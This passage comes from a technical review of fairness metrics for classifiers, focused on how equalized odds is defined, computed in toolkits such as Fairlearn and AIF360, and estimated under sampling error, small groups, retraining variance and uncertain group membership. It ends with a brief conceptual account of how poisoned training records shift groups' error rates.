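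Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) explain in *FairBalance* that a signed average of zero means TPR and FPR add up to the same total in each group (here 0.80 + 0.20 and 0.70 + 0.30). They use the measure to check whether a classifier favours one group over the other, and treat a value of zero as only part of equalized odds. If the TPR gap is also zero, the FPR gap must be zero too, and equalized odds holds.

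Some algebra shows what the signed average leaves out. Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, so it gives positives and negatives equal weight. The gap in balanced accuracy between two groups is ½(TPR gap − FPR gap). For any two numbers, the larger absolute value equals half the absolute value of their sum plus half the absolute value of their difference, so

equalized odds difference = |average odds difference| + |gap in balanced accuracy|.

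In the original example, balanced accuracy is 0.80 in both groups, and the whole difference of 0.10 comes from the classifier's lean towards group A. After the change, the classifier no longer leans towards group A, but balanced accuracy in group B is 0.70, so the whole difference comes from worse predictions for group B. The average odds difference measures only the lean.

Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't help, because the gaps have already cancelled. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) nevertheless uses this formula, and counts results between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives the signed sum of the two gaps as its formula for "Equalized Odds". This sum ranges from −2 to 2, and gaps of opposite sign cancel in it too.

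### What current software computes

Fairlearn, the toolkit that Mittelstadt and colleagues used in their tests of levelling down, returns the larger gap by default (the "worst_case" setting). The "mean" setting averages the absolute gaps.

Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio* records the debate among the toolkit's contributors that led to the alternative. Ian Eisenberg had proposed a separate function for average odds difference, mostly because people discussed the measure and IBM's toolkit included it. A reviewer worried that a very low FPR could offset a very high false negative rate, and generally advised computing the two rates separately. Miro Dudík noticed that IBM's function let the gaps cancel, whereas the proposed one took absolute values first. Two functions with the same name would have given different answers, so he suggested adding a setting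 to the existing function instead. Another contributor was surprised that anyone would allow cancellation, since people look at FPR and TPR separately to see what overall accuracy doesn't show.

IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360) has separate functions for the larger gap, the mean of the absolute gaps and the signed average. All three subtract the "privileged" group's rate from the "unprivileged" group's rate. A second interface to the toolkit uses the name "average odds error" for the mean of the absolute gaps, according to AIF360's documentation. The documentation describes a value of 0 as equality of odds for both averages, but the cancellation example shows that this is wrong for the signed average. In April 2024 a user complained on AIF360's issue tracker that the toolkit wrongly presents the signed average as a relaxation of equalized odds.

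IBM also offers both averages on its commercial data platform. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* (2025) lists a range of 0 to 1 for the signed version but also explains what values below 0 mean. Only the explanation fits a signed measure. The description refers to false positive and false *negative* rates, while the formulas use FPR and TPR. The choice affects a signed average because a TPR gap of +0.10 is a false negative rate gap of −0.10. Using false negative rates would make the original example score 0 and the altered one −0.10, the reverse of the pattern above. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) has similar wording, but the choice doesn't affect the result there because the metric ignores the signs of the gaps.

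In R, yardstick's *R/fair-equalized_odds.R* compares sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) across groups and returns the larger gap, as Fairlearn does by default. Users can supply their own rule for combining the rates. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* returns the signed average of the two gaps and treats values from −0.1 to 0.1 as acceptable. The last classifier in the table above would fall within that range, even though it is wrong about every member of group B. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* also describes 0 as perfect fairness under equalized odds, though it lists as a limitation that opposite gaps can mask each other.

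| Software | Larger absolute gap | Mean of absolute gaps | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Default | Option | No |
| AIF360 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM's data platform | Not among the two averages | Yes | Yes |
| yardstick | Default | Only with a user's own rule | Only with a user's own rule |
| Holistic AI's average odds function | No | No | Yes |

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, each pair has its own gap. By default, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest, separately for TPR and FPR, so the two results may come from different pairs of groups. Fairlearn can also compare each group's rate with the overall rate and return the largest difference. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats comparison with the overall figure as the typical way to define fairness.

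The two methods give different numbers even with two groups. In the original example, the overall TPR is 0.79, which is 0.01 from group A's rate and 0.09 from group B's, so comparing with the overall rate gives 0.09 instead of 0.10. If group A had as many positives and as many negatives as group B, this method would give 0.05, because both overall rates would lie halfway between the groups' rates. Its result therefore depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on how the classifier treats each group.

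Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list further summaries, including the average distance from the groups' mean rate and the variance of the rates. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) compares several groups with a reference group. It finds no consensus on how to judge the groups jointly and considers both an average and a maximum. The average can be small even when one group is served badly. If nine groups match the reference group's TPR and a tenth group's is 0.40 lower, the average gap is 0.04 and the maximum is 0.40.

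Subtracting the smallest rate from the largest has the opposite weakness. Adding a group can raise the result but never lower it, and a few people can determine it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained classifiers on the COMPAS data with all six racial categories. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One classifier had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible score, compared with 0.296 without those eight people.

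Including small groups could even reverse a conclusion. Narla also adjusted the classifiers towards demographic parity and measured the gap in positive predictions, again as the largest rate minus the smallest. For one classifier, the adjustment seemed to widen the gap from 0.545 to 0.714, but among groups with at least 30 test records it narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. However, Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may further marginalize people who are already marginalized, since nobody then checks how the model treats them. Chance alone also tends to inflate such summaries, especially when groups are small.

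AIF360's functions compare only two sides, privileged and unprivileged, so they don't require a choice of summary. Users with more groups can place several on one side, but this hides differences within that side. For example, two groups with TPRs of 0.90 and 0.50 and equal numbers of positives would count as one group with a TPR of 0.70.

### Intersecting attributes

Checking sex and race separately can miss large differences between combined groups. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.90 for white women and black men and 0.50 for white men and black women, with equally many positives in all four groups. The TPR is then 0.70 for women, men, black people and white people. Neither check shows a TPR gap, but the largest gap among the four combined groups is 0.40. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes the general point that equal rates on each attribute put no limit on the gap between combinations.

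If users supply several attributes, Fairlearn computes the rates for every combination and leaves a blank for any that the data do not contain. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) summarizes such groups with a worst-case measure, which subtracts the lowest value from the highest, and an average-case measure, which averages how far each group's value is from the whole population's. Yu and colleagues extend the signed average by adding each group's TPR and FPR and taking half the difference between the highest and lowest totals, so opposite gaps in the two rates still cancel.

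The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 groups. In the Adult census data, Lum and colleagues found combinations of race and sex with fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with only one.

### Differences and ratios

Yeh and colleagues begin their comparison of differences and ratios with a model whose FPR is 0.02 for black people and 0.01 for white people. Black people are twice as likely to receive a false positive, but the difference is only 0.01, which may look negligible. Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams that had used either measure in training why they chose it. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers did.

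To put both measures on a scale where 0 is best, Yeh and colleagues subtract the ratio from 1. This quantity equals the difference divided by the higher of the two rates:

1 − ratio = difference / higher rate.

The value 1 − ratio is the difference divided by the higher rate. Since the higher rate is at most 1, this value is never smaller than the difference. An upper limit on it therefore also limits the difference, but a small difference does not guarantee a ratio close to 1. For a given difference, the two measures are further apart when the rates are low. If both rates lie between 0.55 and 0.95, a difference of 0.10 corresponds to a value of 1 − ratio between 0.11 and 0.15. If they lie between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference corresponds to a value between 0.24 and 0.91.

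Yeh and colleagues tested 1.5 million simple classifiers with random weights on COMPAS and on LIAR, a collection of statements labelled as true or false. When they removed the sensitive attribute and features closely related to it, the differences in error rates shrank, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. They also trained classifiers with a limit on either the difference or the ratio. The choice hardly mattered with one training method, but with another, limiting the difference in COMPAS false negative rates produced models whose ratios varied widely. They recommend the ratio unless an application gives a reason to prefer the difference, and advise anyone who uses the difference to report both.

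The difference is more useful than this recommendation implies. It shows how many people are affected. False positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by 100 false positives per 10,000 negatives, and rates of 0.40 and 0.20 differ by 2,000, but the ratio is 0.50 in both cases. The ratio is also unstable when rates are near zero. If a classifier made one false positive among group A's 400 negatives and none among group B's 150, that single error would make the ratio 0, its worst value.

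A ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. With TPRs of 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio is 0.99, but the corresponding false negative rates of 0.01 and 0.02 have a ratio of 0.50. The difference is 0.01 either way. Yeh and colleagues use false negative rates, whereas Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio uses TPRs, so the two can give opposite impressions of the same classifier. Yeh and colleagues, whose analysis covers only two groups, accept that a law might require the difference, or that using the difference might make the mathematics of training easier. Publishing each group's TPR and FPR would let readers calculate either measure.

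### Two meanings of "EOD"

Many papers use the abbreviation "EOD", which has two common meanings. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) and *FairRF* (2026), like Yu and colleagues, use it for equal opportunity difference, the gap in TPR alone. *KAISEN* (2026) and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) use it for equalized odds, measured as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

The TPR gap alone can never exceed the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, so papers that use only the TPR gap tend to report lower numbers. If a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 in both groups and FPRs of 0.20 and 0.50, its "EOD" is 0 when the term means the TPR gap and 0.30 when it means the larger of the two gaps.

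A metric's full name does not always identify its formula. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which introduces the FairGround collection of fairness datasets, defines "Equalized Odds Difference" using only TPRs. Conversely, *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) defines "equal opportunity difference" as the larger of the two gaps. "Average odds difference" is also ambiguous, since *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* averages absolute gaps and *FairRF* averages signed ones.

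Two papers can therefore use the same data and the same metric name and still report results that are not comparable. Narla took several datasets from FairGround and reported an "EOD" that covers both TPR and FPR, so those figures cannot be compared with the "EOD" defined in the FairGround paper.

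## Estimating the difference from a finite sample

Hardt and colleagues worked with the true rates of a whole population and set sampling error aside because they considered it minor for reasonably balanced data. Many test sets are not balanced. In the 1,000-person example, group A has 400 positives and group B has only 50. Another 50 positives drawn from the same population could easily have produced a different TPR for group B.

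### Precision depends on the smallest cell

A rate measured on a cell of m people varies from sample to sample with variance r(1 − r)/m, where r is the true rate. The cells contain different people, so the variance of a gap is the sum of two such terms. For the TPR gap,

variance = TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) / (positives in A) + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B) / (positives in B).

The formula for the FPR gap uses FPRs and negatives instead. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent version that starts from each group's size and base rate. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval, which contains the true gap in about 95% of samples.

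| | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance from group A | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Variance from group B | 0.0042 | 0.0006 |
| Standard error | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| 95% interval | −0.03 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

Although the two measured gaps are the same size, the data are compatible with equal TPRs but not with equal FPRs. Group B's 50 positives account for 91% of the variance of the TPR gap. Adding 1,200 positives to group A would narrow the margin of error only from ±0.133 to ±0.129, while adding 50 to group B would narrow it to ±0.098. The total size of a test set is therefore a poor guide to how precisely it measures equalized odds.

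The COMPAS gaps are much too large to be sampling error. In ProPublica's data, the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.23 for the TPR gap between black and white defendants and 0.18 to 0.25 for the FPR gap. But many experiments hold out only a fifth of the records for testing, as Mehrabi and colleagues did. With a fifth as many records in each cell, the margins would grow to about ±0.08 for the TPR gap and ±0.07 for the FPR gap.

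### How chance inflates the difference

Sampling error is as likely to raise a signed gap as to lower it, so estimates of the TPR gap, the FPR gap and their signed average are correct on average. Estimates of the equalized odds difference tend to be too high, because taking absolute values turns negative errors into positive ones, and taking the larger gap tends to select the one that sampling error has increased.

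Suppose the true rates are equal. The measured gaps x and y are then pure error, roughly normal, with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂. The larger of |x| and |y| always equals ½|x + y| + ½|x − y|. Since x and y come from different people, x + y and x − y both have standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²), and the average size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Therefore

expected equalized odds difference ≈ √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

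With the example's cell sizes, and a true TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20 in both groups, σ₁ is 0.060 and σ₂ is 0.038. The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its expected measured difference is about 0.057. More than half of such test sets would show a difference above 0.05, and about one in ten would show 0.10 or more. Halving the bias would take four times as much data. Averaging the two absolute gaps instead of taking the larger reduces the expected value to 0.039 but doesn't remove the bias. The bias also remains when the groups really differ. If both true gaps were 0.10, the measured difference would average about 0.13.

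More groups make the problem worse. If ten groups each had 50 positives and a true TPR of 0.80, the highest measured TPR would exceed the lowest by about 0.17 on average.

Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in six summaries of group disparities, including the range and the variance of the rates. In one simulation they divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. An auditor who compared 40 language groups with 15 age groups could therefore conclude that a model was less fair by language than by age when there was no real difference.

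The expected variance of the measured rates is the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting an estimate of the second term removes the bias. For example, if 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.80, the measured rates will have an average variance of 0.0032, all of it from sampling.

A confidence interval for the corrected variance needs a further correction. It is usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure on each. Resampling adds a second layer of sampling error about as large as the first, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result as from the original estimate. In 1,000 simulations with 100 groups and 5,000 people, they counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance.

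| | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals for the variance of TPR by race and by age excluded zero, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The method does not correct the largest gap, so it can't correct an equalized odds difference. An auditor can instead publish the value expected under equal rates, 0.057 in the example, beside the measured one.

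### Rates from a handful of people

If a cell has three positives, its measured TPR can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and if it has none, the TPR is undefined. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) studied how such small counts distort 21 measures in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*. They use "bias" to mean that particular sample sizes can shift the scores away from the population's value. This differs from the upward bias of the equalized odds difference, since the TPR measured in a non-empty cell is correct on average.

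Their remedy uses data from everyone outside the group. They convert these people's four outcome counts into shares, multiply each share by a constant λ, and add the results to the small group's counts. Values of λ between 5 and 20 worked well. They tested the method on COMPAS and on census income data by repeatedly drawing samples of 5 to 150 people from each of ten groups and comparing the estimates with the full group's score. The method reduced the average squared error in every comparison.

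Smoothing makes each rate more accurate but also moves the groups' rates closer together. Suppose group B had only 40 people, with 7 true positives, 3 false negatives, 3 false positives and 27 true negatives, so that its TPR was still 0.70 and its FPR 0.10. Smoothing towards group A with λ = 20 adds 8, 2, 2 and 8 to these counts. The TPR rises to 15/20 = 0.75, which halves the gap with group A, and the FPR rises to 5/40 = 0.125. An auditor who uses these smoothed rates to look for unequal treatment is therefore assuming some equality in advance.

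Standard intervals can also be badly wrong for small cells. If a group has two positives and the classifier finds both, the measured TPR is 1 and r(1 − r)/m is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. Wilson's score interval instead contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the data, which here are 0.34 to 1. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for a model's TPR and 1 − FPR in subgroups of patients.

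A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the rate might be before anyone sees the data. With a flat prior, every TPR from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After t true positives and f false negatives, the TPR has a beta distribution with parameters t + 1 and f + 1. Two true positives and no false negatives, for example, give a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.99. To get an interval for the gap between two groups, a computer draws thousands of values for each group's rate from these distributions and subtracts one group's values from the other's.

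Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose a method according to the size of the group. They use the normal approximation if there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions both inside and outside the group, and the Bayesian method otherwise. The table shows some of their intervals for the demographic parity gap between each group and everyone else in the Adult data.

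| Group | People | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −0.20 to −0.19 | −0.20 to −0.19 | −0.19 to 0.49 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.27 to 0.04 | −0.20 to 0.07 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.10 |

For the group of two people, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both suggest near-certainty. Only the Bayesian interval reflects how little one can learn from so small a sample. With 1,522 people, the choice of method makes no difference.

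Ferrara and colleagues prove their main limit theorem for demographic parity. A general version covers any smooth function of the outcome probabilities, so it covers the TPR gap and the FPR gap separately. They apply it to equal opportunity, where the intervals are wider because only the positives count. It doesn't cover the equalized odds difference when the true rates are equal, because the larger of the two absolute gaps is not a smooth function at zero. By their rule, both gaps in the 1,000-person example need the Bayesian method, since group B has only 15 false negatives and 15 false positives.

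A Bayesian estimate of the equalized odds difference also depends on the prior. Flat priors treat the groups' rates as unrelated, which makes nearly equal rates unlikely a priori. With flat priors, the probability that the true difference exceeds 0.05 would be about one half even if the measured rates in the example were exactly 0.80 and 0.20 in both groups. A prior under which the groups' rates are probably similar would give a lower probability, but the auditor would have to justify that assumption.

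### What a bootstrap interval can show

The bootstrap is popular because it needs no formula and works the same way for any measure. For the equalized odds difference, the auditor repeatedly resamples the test set, calculates the difference each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. The method has two weaknesses for this measure.

In very small cells, resampling can only repeat the same few people. If a group has only two positives and the model classifies both correctly, all of the group's positives in every resample will be true positives. A resample may also include no one from a cell, which leaves a rate undefined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* bootstraps a measure of how well a model ranks patients, and skips any resample that has only positives or only negatives. Skipping these resamples keeps the program running but discards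 evidence of how little data there is.

The other weakness is that the equalized odds difference can't be negative, so its interval will almost always lie above zero even when the true rates are equal. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports 95% bootstrap intervals for a classifier that assigns documents to legal articles. For ethnicity, the difference was 0.456 on Article 6 (interval 0.158 to 0.789) and 0.040 on Article 3 (interval 0.013 to 0.145). Neither interval contains zero, but that is not evidence of a violation. The Article 3 interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, the pattern upward bias produces. Intervals for the signed TPR and FPR gaps would not have this problem.

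The same work compares the classifier with a version trained to be fairer and concludes from their heavily overlapping intervals that the training made no detectable difference. Overlap is a weak test when two classifiers are evaluated on the same people, because much of the sampling error affects both results and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Bootstrapping the change between the two classifiers would be more sensitive.

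### Testing for unequal rates

A two-proportion test divides a gap by its standard error, calculated as if the groups had the same rate. In the example, the TPR gap is 1.63 standard errors from zero. If the groups' true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. The FPR gap is 2.76 standard errors from zero, and the corresponding probability is about 0.6%.

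Equalized odds fails if either gap is real, so testing both gives two chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. The FPR gap is still significant at the resulting 2.5% level, so the example violates equalized odds. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the same correction when it compares each subgroup with all other patients. With more groups, the correction requires a larger sample. Comparing both rates in ten subgroups takes 20 tests, and keeping the same chance of detecting a given gap then requires almost twice as many people.

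Testing the equalized odds difference directly is less effective. One option is a permutation test, which shuffles group membership among people with the same true label and recalculates the difference thousands of times to show how large it could be by chance. In the example, about 11% of shuffles would give a difference of 0.10 or more, so this test would miss the violation that the FPR test detects. Most of the chance variation comes from group B's 50 positives, and it hides the more precisely measured FPR gap. Dividing each gap by its standard error before taking the larger one solves this problem. *FairTree* (2026) uses permutation tests to look for group gaps in a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, and evaluates the tests on simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 people.

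Failure to find a gap doesn't show that the rates are equal. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing a tolerance in advance. An outside auditor would test whether the gap exceeds it, so that a significant result means the model is unfair, while a company might test whether the gap is smaller, so that a significant result means the model is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.05, the example's data would support neither conclusion, because both 95% intervals contain that value.

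### How many people an audit needs

Singh and colleagues also give a formula for planning an audit. Let σ_A²/n_A and σ_B²/n_B be the variances of the two groups' measured rates, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people sampled from each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap τ above a tolerance t at the usual 5% level, the smallest possible total sample is

n = [2.80 × (σ_A + σ_B) / (τ − t)]².

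This assumes the auditor samples the groups in proportion to σ_A and σ_B, not equally or by population share. For TPR, σ² is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the group's base rate. A low base rate raises the number of people needed, because most of those sampled will be negatives, which don't count toward the TPR.

Applied to the 1,000-person example with a tolerance of zero, the formula and its counterpart for a fixed mix of groups give these results.

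| | True TPR gap of 0.10 | True FPR gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection with the existing 1,000 people | 31% | 89% |
| People needed, with 80% from group A | about 3,600 | about 790 |
| People needed, with the best mix | about 1,700 | about 650 |

The best sample for estimating the TPR difference draws only 38% of its people from group A, although that group makes up 80% of the population in the example. The best sample for the FPR difference draws 62% from group A, so an audit of equalized odds has to compromise between the two. Raising the tolerance to 0.05 would quadruple the sample sizes needed with the best mixes, because the test would then have to distinguish a difference of 0.10 from 0.05 instead of from zero.

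Singh and colleagues trained a model on a census dataset to predict incomes above $50,000 and found TPRs of 0.79 for white people and 0.68 for black people. Detecting that gap would require 1,379 people, compared with 855 for the model's demographic parity gap of 0.09. The gap in true negative rates, which is the same size as the FPR gap, was 0.03 and would require 6,540 people to detect. The calculation requires a guess at the rates beforehand, from earlier audits or a small pilot study, and the answers are rough.

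Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. For demographic parity, Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a classifier gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, before the data can show that it is at a disadvantage.

Concentration bounds offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form used by *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), guarantees that a measured rate is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if the cell holds at least

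ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

people. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 people. Equalized odds involves four rates, and splitting the 5% risk of failure equally among them raises the requirement to 1,015 people per cell. The equalized odds difference is then within 0.10 of its true value, since each gap combines two rates. Group B's positives make up 5% of the example's population, so an ordinary random sample would have to include about 20,000 people to fill that cell.

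Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved a bound of this kind for equalized odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. The error it allows shrinks with the square root of the expected number of people in the smallest cell. Such bounds are conservative because they hold for any true rates. With the actual 1,000 people, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about ±0.30 for the TPR gap, more than twice the ±0.13 from the normal approximation. These bounds are therefore better suited to proofs about learning algorithms than to audits.

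### Training the same model again

All these intervals describe uncertainty about one fixed classifier. Retraining with the same records and settings can still produce different gaps, because training usually involves random choices.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks to predict income from census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used the same split between training and test data in all 50 runs, so differences between runs did not come from testing on different people. Their fairness measure, the mean of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, varied widely across the runs, while a standard measure of overall performance varied much less.

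This variation could have come from the network's random starting weights or from the random order in which it processed the training records. Most of it disappeared when Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and changed only the weights, but it remained when they fixed the weights and changed only the order. The records processed last had the strongest influence. Predictions changed most often in the smallest cell, women with high incomes. Rearranging the records for one final pass through the data, without altering any of them, was enough to widen the gap deliberately.

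The measured gap also varied from one training pass to the next within a single run, about as much as it did between separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the gap at many points late in one run, which takes less computation than training the model repeatedly. They checked this on small networks whose accuracy had already levelled off, and it may not hold in other settings.

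Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data instead. They split each dataset into training and test sets ten times, and for each split trained 101 models on random resamples of the training set. For nearly a quarter of defendants in COMPAS, models of one type split about evenly on whether the defendant would be arrested again. Yet the average gaps between groups were small. For another type of model, the average FPR was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. The gap of 2.1 percentage points had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the ten splits.

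Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets show nearly equal error rates between groups once this variation is taken into account, and that studies based on a few models are unreliable. Their warning about small numbers of models is well supported, but their conclusion about equality is weaker. The 2.1-point figure is the difference between the groups' average rates, so gaps in opposite directions in different models cancel out. A court or bank would use one model, and that model's gap would affect the people assessed with it. The result also does not contradict ProPublica's finding, which concerned Northpointe's score and not models newly trained on the same records.

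Newer work shows that uncertainty from a finite test set is largely separate from variation between training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained a speech recognition model with six random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. They measured gaps in word error rate, not equalized odds. For black speakers, the group with the most errors, the error rates from the six runs spanned 4.68 percentage points, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. In a comparison by accent, they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between runs fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced the variation between runs on most measures.

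The variation between seeds can be small. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems and methods for making their predictions fairer, found practically identical TPRs and FPRs across 20 seeds for each gender and residency group. Among the age groups, only the FPR of the smallest, which had 778 people, changed measurably, and the change stayed within 0.005. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for each model rather than assume a typical value.

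Repeated training doesn't reduce sampling error, since every run is evaluated on the same test set. Suppose the example's TPR gap had a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, in addition to its sampling error of 0.068. The combined standard error would be 0.074 for one run and 0.069 for the average of ten. Error bars based only on the variation between the ten runs would show a standard error of about 0.01. Repeated random splits change the test set too, but they draw on the same limited collection of people, so the spread of results across splits isn't a reliable standard error for the wider population either.

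A trained model can give different results on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained models, test records and thresholds fixed and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. They used census, mortgage and hospital data, and a model passed their audit if its gap was no more than 0.05. Switching to less precise arithmetic changed some individual decisions but no audit verdicts in the main tests. When they weighted the census records to represent the population, however, the switch moved one gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501, which changed the verdict from pass to fail.

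Compressing a model to save computing power had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a language model with 24 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, it labelled 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. Its equalized odds gap by sex fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394, which changed the verdict from fail to pass. But a 95% interval for the change included zero, so this is not evidence that compression made the model fairer. In a smaller language model and two simpler kinds of model, compression changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit, and none of the other 43. A sampling interval that contains the limit is therefore a useful sign that a technical change may alter the verdict.

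### When group membership is uncertain

Every method so far requires the auditor to know each person's group. Organisations often don't record race or other sensitive attributes, and people may decline to disclose them. Auditors then have to guess each person's group, for instance from surnames and addresses, or work with totals.

Random mistakes in guessing make the gaps look smaller. Suppose that, in the example, the guess puts 10% of each group's members in the other group, regardless of how the classifier labelled them. The people guessed to be positives in group B would then be 45 real members of group B and 40 members of group A. Their TPR would be (45 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.80)/85 = 0.75, and the TPR of the positives guessed to be in group A would stay at 0.80. In general,

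measured TPR gap = (share of real A members among positives guessed A − share among positives guessed B) × true TPR gap.

Here the multiplier is 0.99 − 0.47 = 0.52, so the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The FPR gap falls only to 0.07, because group B has more negatives and the wrong guesses dilute them less. An auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong in each cell can divide the measured gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap, but this also divides the standard error by the multiplier, which makes it larger.

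The correction fails if the mistakes are related to the predictions. Suppose the guess is wrong only for five of group B's true positives, who live in areas where most people belong to group A. Counting them in group A lowers group B's measured TPR to 30/45 = 0.67 and leaves group A's at 0.80, so the gap grows to 0.14. Better-off members of a poorer group may well be more likely both to live in such areas and to be approved for a loan, so exaggerated gaps are a realistic possibility.

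An auditor can split each person between groups in proportion to their estimated probability of belonging to each. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A adds 0.7 to that group's counts and 0.3 to group B's. This gives the correct rates if the probabilities are accurate among people with the same true label, and if the prediction is unrelated to the real group among people who share both a true label and a probability. The second condition is hard to meet. If the surnames and addresses carried no information about group, everyone would get the same probability and the measured gap would be zero, whatever the true gap was.

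Leaving out people with missing data assumes that the classifier treats them like the rest of their group. Giving them their own category avoids that assumption but can have odd consequences. In *Fairness Theatre*, people of unknown age formed the smallest category, and the correction method automatically treated them as the disadvantaged group. The American mortgage data in Zhang and Chu's study have a "joint" category for applications in which the two applicants differ in race, ethnicity or sex. This category describes the application rather than either applicant.

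Population totals alone usually leave a very wide range of possible TPR gaps. Suppose an auditor in the example knows that the classifier found 355 of 450 positives, and that 50 of the 450 belong to group B, but not which ones. If all 50 were among the 95 people the classifier missed, the TPR would be 0 in group B and 0.89 in group A. If all 50 were among those it found, the TPRs would be 1 in group B and 0.76 in group A. The TPR gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.89, and collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range. Totals for small areas help if the groups live apart. In an area where everyone belongs to group B, the overall TPR is group B's TPR there, although the rate may differ for members of group B who live elsewhere.

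## Poisoning ordinary classifiers: what happens to group error rates

Poisoning experiments test the clean and the poisoned classifier on the same people, so a change in the gaps between groups' error rates comes from either the poisoning or the randomness of training. Most of these experiments use ordinary classifiers, trained only to predict well. Chang and colleagues, and later Van and colleagues, studied a different problem by attacking classifiers trained under a fairness constraint.

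### How false records move the boundary

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability that a person's label is positive, given their features, and labels them positive if that probability is above one half. Suppose someone adds records of positive people from group A and negative people from group B to the training data. Membership of group A then looks like evidence for a positive label, so weaker evidence from the other features is enough for a member of group A to be labeled positive, while a member of group B needs stronger evidence. As a result, more of group A's negatives are labeled positive, which raises that group's FPR, and more of group B's positives are labeled negative, which lowers that group's TPR.

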